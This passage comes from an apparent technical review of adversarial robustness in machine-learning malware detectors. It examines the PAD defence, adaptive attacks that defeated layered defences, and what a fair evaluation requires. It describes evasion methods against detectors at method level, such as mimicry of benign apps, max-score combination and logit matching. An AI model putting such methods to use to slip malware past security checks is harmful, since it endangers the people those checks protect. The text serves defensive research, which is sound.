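The formula also has a mathematical purpose. A gradient search can get stuck on a minor peak of a bumpy function, but a concave function has only one peak. Li and colleagues designed the checking network so that, with a large enough λ, subtracting its score makes the objective concave. They then prove that after T steps, the search has at most this fraction of the distance to the highest possible value left to cover:

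exp(−(T/d) × ρ)

where d is the number of features and ρ depends on the curvature of the two networks and is at most 1. PAD uses 10,000 features, so after 100 steps the fraction is at least exp(−0.01), or 99%. The theorem thus guarantees only about 1% of the possible progress, and probably less. The search may do much better in practice, but the case for PAD has to rest on experiments.

The researchers tested it on two datasets, Drebin and Malscan, against attackers who knew about both networks and tried to fool them. The table shows robust accuracy for some of the attacks. "Check alone" is an ordinary classifier with an unhardened checking network, and "hardening alone" is adversarial training on a mixture of three PGD attacks.

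| Dataset and attack | No defence | Check alone | Hardening alone | PAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drebin, PGD | 0% | 0.1% | 80.9% | 89.7% |
| Drebin, repeated PGD mixture | 0% | 0% | 69.6% | 88.7% |
| Drebin, mimicry of 30 apps | 10.0% | 10.0% | 70.6% | 74.3% |
| Malscan, PGD | 0% | 1.2% | 71.7% | 84.9% |
| Malscan, repeated PGD mixture | 0% | 0.9% | 47.1% | 83.5% |
| Malscan, mimicry of 10 apps | 17.1% | 17.1% | 60.7% | 59.9% |
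| Malscan, mimicry of 30 apps | 7.0% | 7.0% | 52.5% | 53.7% |

The check was almost useless on its own, but combining it with hardening helped a great deal against gradient attacks. On Malscan, the combination raised robust accuracy from 47.1% to 83.5% against the repeated mixture, an attack that restarts each time from its best previous result.

The combination did little against mimicry, in which the attacker makes the malware resemble each of several harmless apps in turn and uses whichever version gets through. The attacker must be able to query the networks but doesn't need to know their internals. Mimicry was the most successful attack on PAD, and an attacker is free to choose it, so the worst results for each defence are the ones to compare. On that measure, PAD improved on hardening alone by only 4.6 points on Drebin and 6.6 on Malscan. The paper's abstract reports accuracy above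 83.45% against 27 attacks, but that figure excludes the strongest forms of mimicry.

PAD also raised more false alarms. Even without the "not sure" verdicts, false positives rose from 0.45% to 2.36% on Drebin and from 2.7% to 8.6% on Malscan. The F1 score on Drebin fell from 96.5% to 90.4%. With more weight on adversarial examples in training, robust accuracy against mimicry on Drebin reached 85.3%, but the F1 score dropped to 78.1%.

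The paper defines a successful attack as one that misleads both networks, so a "not sure" verdict counts as a success for the defender. This is reasonable only if the person who analyses the app further recognises the malware, and the experiment did not include that step. The check was set to flag 5% of unaltered validation apps, so it could also create considerable work for analysts.

The researchers also built real apps from three of the attacks. In a sample of 100 apps from Drebin, 80 of the originals passed an automated test of whether they ran normally, compared with 65 to 68 of the modified versions, so some of the evasions counted in feature space would not be working malware. PAD resisted the modified apps about as well as Microsoft's scanner on VirusTotal and less well than Avira's and ESET's, although the attacker knew PAD's features but not the scanners'.

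### Does hardening make explanations steadier?

Explanations are more useful to analysts and automatic checks if an attacker cannot easily change them. There is some theoretical reason to expect hardening to help. PAD's proofs assume that the loss is smooth, which means that for some constant L,

‖∇F(x) − ∇F(x′)‖ ≤ L × ‖x − x′‖

Gradients also serve as explanations, so the inequality limits how far an attacker can shift an explanation that is based on the gradient of the loss. Li and colleagues cite earlier work to argue that making a model more robust can lower L.

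For malware, however, the limit may be too loose to be useful. If an attacker adds 100 yes-or-no features, the distance ‖x − x′‖ is the square root of 100, or 10. The limit therefore allows the explanation to change ten times as much as it could with one added feature.

An explanation can also change while the verdict stays the same, because an unchanged score fixes only the sum of the IG attributions. Suppose the attributions for a neural network's verdict are 1.2 for an app's permission to send texts and 0.9 for its web address. An attacker who shifted these to 0.6 and 1.5 would leave the total and the verdict unchanged, but an analyst would see the address as the main reason for the alert.

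Hardening can also change what a normal explanation looks like. When Floris and colleagues hardened a web application firewall, it gave less weight to the rules that their attack had avoided triggering. A check trained on the old model's explanations might therefore raise false alarms after every hardened update, unless the defender also retrained the check.

There is still a good argument for combining adversarial training with explanations. In the earlier worked example, malware could evade the hardened detector using the payment library, but the detector's explanation would show one large harmless-looking contribution cancelling out several suspicious ones. A check for this pattern might catch a change that adversarial training had missed, unless the attacker spread the effect over many small components.

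These are still only arguments, because none of the experiments on security tools discussed here measured how far an attacker could move a detector's attributions before and after hardening. Whether hardened detectors give steadier explanations remains an open question.

### Why adding layers often fails

In *Adversarial Example Defenses*, He, Wei and colleagues (2017) tested on image classifiers whether several weak defences can combine into a strong one. They distinguish static attackers, who use existing attacks and ignore the defence, from adaptive attackers, who take the defence into account. Their adaptive attacks defeated all three combined defences they tested, with only small changes to the images.

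One of these defences, feature squeezing, compares a classifier's output on the original image with its output on two simplified versions. One version has fewer colours, which removes small changes to many pixels. The other is smoothed, which removes large changes to a few pixels. In an earlier test against attackers who did not adapt to the defence, it was 99.7% accurate at telling attacked images from ordinary ones. He et al. nevertheless fooled it with every image they attacked. On handwritten digits, this took changes only 23% larger than those needed to defeat colour reduction alone.

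Li, Akil and Bertino suggest running two malware detectors hardened against different attacks, but an attacker may look for a change that gets past both. This is harder with malware than with images because the altered file still has to work, but the attacker can also make much larger changes.

He and colleagues also combined three detectors of adversarial images that other researchers had designed independently. The system raised an alarm if any of the three did. To attack it, they used the highest of the three scores,

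D(x) = max(D₁(x), D₂(x), D₃(x))

An image gets past all three detectors if their combined score, D(x), stays below the alarm threshold, so the attacker has to solve one optimisation problem instead of three. The changes to the image had to be 60% larger than those needed to fool an undefended network, but they were still imperceptible.

The layers added so little because they tended to fail together. Images designed to fool only Gong and colleagues' detector also fooled Feinman and colleagues' detector 96% of the time, and images designed to fool Metzen and colleagues' detector did so 92% of the time. As a second layer, Feinman and colleagues' detector would have caught only 4 to 8% of these images. In the opposite direction, the figures were 18 and 21%. Multiplying the failure rates of separate layers is therefore wrong unless tests show that the layers fail independently.

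By 2020, most researchers who proposed a defence were testing it against adaptive attacks. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) examined thirteen such defences from leading conferences and got past all of them, often with simpler attacks than the designers had used. They also found that many combinations of a new technique with adversarial training were less robust than adversarial training alone, although many papers had claimed that their technique worked even better in such a combination.

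The worst case was a defence that replaced part of the network with a function that keeps only the largest values in each layer. Its designers reported 50.0% accuracy under attack when they combined it with adversarial training, but Tramèr and colleagues reduced this to 0.16%. The function makes the loss change so abruptly that gradients are a poor guide, so PGD, which follows gradients, had found few of the model's weaknesses. This made the model look robust in tests, and it may also have made the adversarial training less effective, because a model learns little from attacks that fail.

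Another defence blended each image with other images before classifying it. The adversarially trained model it was added to was 42.5% accurate under attack without blending, and the designers reported about 57% with it. When Tramèr and colleagues included the blending step in their attack, accuracy fell to 43.9%, which shows that nearly all of the protection had come from the adversarial training.

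The most relevant case for explanation checks is a detector that adds random noise to an image and looks for abnormal changes in the network's class scores, z. It had reportedly detected 71.4% of attacks. Tramèr and colleagues picked an ordinary image xₜ from another class and altered the attacked image x′ to minimise

‖z(x′) − z(xₜ)‖²

so that the network's scores for the two images became nearly the same. The detector then caught at most 17% of attacks, and none after they adjusted the attack to allow for the noise. An attacker could try to defeat an explanation check in the same way, by copying the explanation of a real harmless app. Mimicry, the best attack on PAD, also works by copying harmless apps.

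Adversarial training may make this kind of copying harder. Tramèr and colleagues cite work by Engstrom and colleagues showing that it is hard to match another image's scores on an adversarially trained network, but they leave open how well the noise check would work on such a network. That difficulty is one of the better reasons to build checks on adversarially trained models, though the evidence comes only from images.

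Their lessons also cast some doubt on PAD's better results. An attack that takes a defence into account should normally do better than one that ignores it. On Malscan, however, one of the main attacks left PAD's accuracy at 96.7% when the attack ignored the checking network and 97.5% when it took the network into account. On Drebin, five attacks designed to defeat such checks left accuracy at 97.6%, the same as with no attack, although ordinary PGD reduced it to 89.7%. Li and colleagues attribute this partly to the concave loss. But the specialised attacks may have been poorly suited to PAD, and a better one might lower accuracy further than mimicry did. PAD's worst results, 74.3% and 53.7%, are therefore best read as upper limits on its robustness.

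### What a fair test would require

These failures, together with the problems in the security experiments, suggest what a fair test of a combined system would need:

- The attacker knows about every layer and tries to get past all of them. Tramèr and colleagues often did best by targeting the one or two parts on which a complicated defence really depended.
- The researchers try different kinds of search, including black-box ones, and run each until it stops improving. Against one ensemble of networks, taking larger steps cut accuracy from 48% to 26%. More steps, repeated attempts and a second type of attack brought it to 0%.
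- The attacks produce working programs or valid traffic, and some use changes that the defender did not train on.
- The attacker adapts after every update and can also submit files that may end up in the training data.
- Real analysts review the flagged files among a realistic number of false alarms, and the results include their mistakes and the time they spend.
- The researchers compare the whole system with the hardened detector alone, at the same false-positive rate, and count all the malware that gets through.

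Even a test like this could show only that particular attacks failed. Tramèr and colleagues stress that no single strategy would have worked against all thirteen defences and that adapting an attack to a new defence cannot be automated.

No published study appears to pass such a test, or even to combine a hardened detector, explanations and real analysts against an attacker who knows about all three. *REPLICANT* combines hardening with labelling, but its attackers never adapt and it uses stored labels instead of analysts. PAD faces adaptive attacks, but nobody examines the apps it is unsure about, and the researchers split their data at random, so the experiments barely test the effects of concept drift. Yang, Lie and Papernot assumed a perfect analyst, and Sharma and colleagues never tested their explanation check against an attacker who targeted it.

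The analysts are probably the hardest part to include in the test. An attacker can query a model thousands of times while refining a disguise, but analysts who have seen an early version may recognise the next one, so each round would need new analysts. Researchers could instead train a model to imitate analysts' recorded decisions, refine the attack against that model and use real analysts only for the final round. This would require fewer analysts, but it might underestimate an attacker who exploits a weakness in the analysts' judgement that the model lacks.
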